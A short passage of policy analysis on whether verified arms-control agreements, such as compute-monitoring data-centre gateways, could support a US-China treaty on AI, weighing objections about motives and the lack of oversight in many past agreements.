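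*If you can't trust, then verify*, an August 2026 essay, notes that the United States made verified nuclear agreements with Moscow for decades without trusting it. It suggests that a data-centre gateway like Cankaya and colleagues' could make similar agreements possible for AI. This is a good reply to the claim that trust must come first. But the Americans and Soviets limited weapons that both already had in large numbers, and neither expected to win outright by building a few more. Daley makes a similar distinction, and points out that verification can't create a wish for restraint where none exists.

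The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that methods for counting and capping weapons do not apply to AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the rivalry is an industrial competition for chips, factories, energy and talent. But the United States already counts chips and caps what some foreign companies can rent, so computing can be measured. The objection is more convincing as a claim about motives, because Washington imposes those limits on a rival to stay ahead, while a treaty would require it to accept similar limits itself.

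Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, which Uppsala University (2026) attributes to political choice. A treaty based only on what Trump and Xi announced in Shenzhen would also have none. It would require no surveillance of computing, but neither country would have any assurance that the other was complying.
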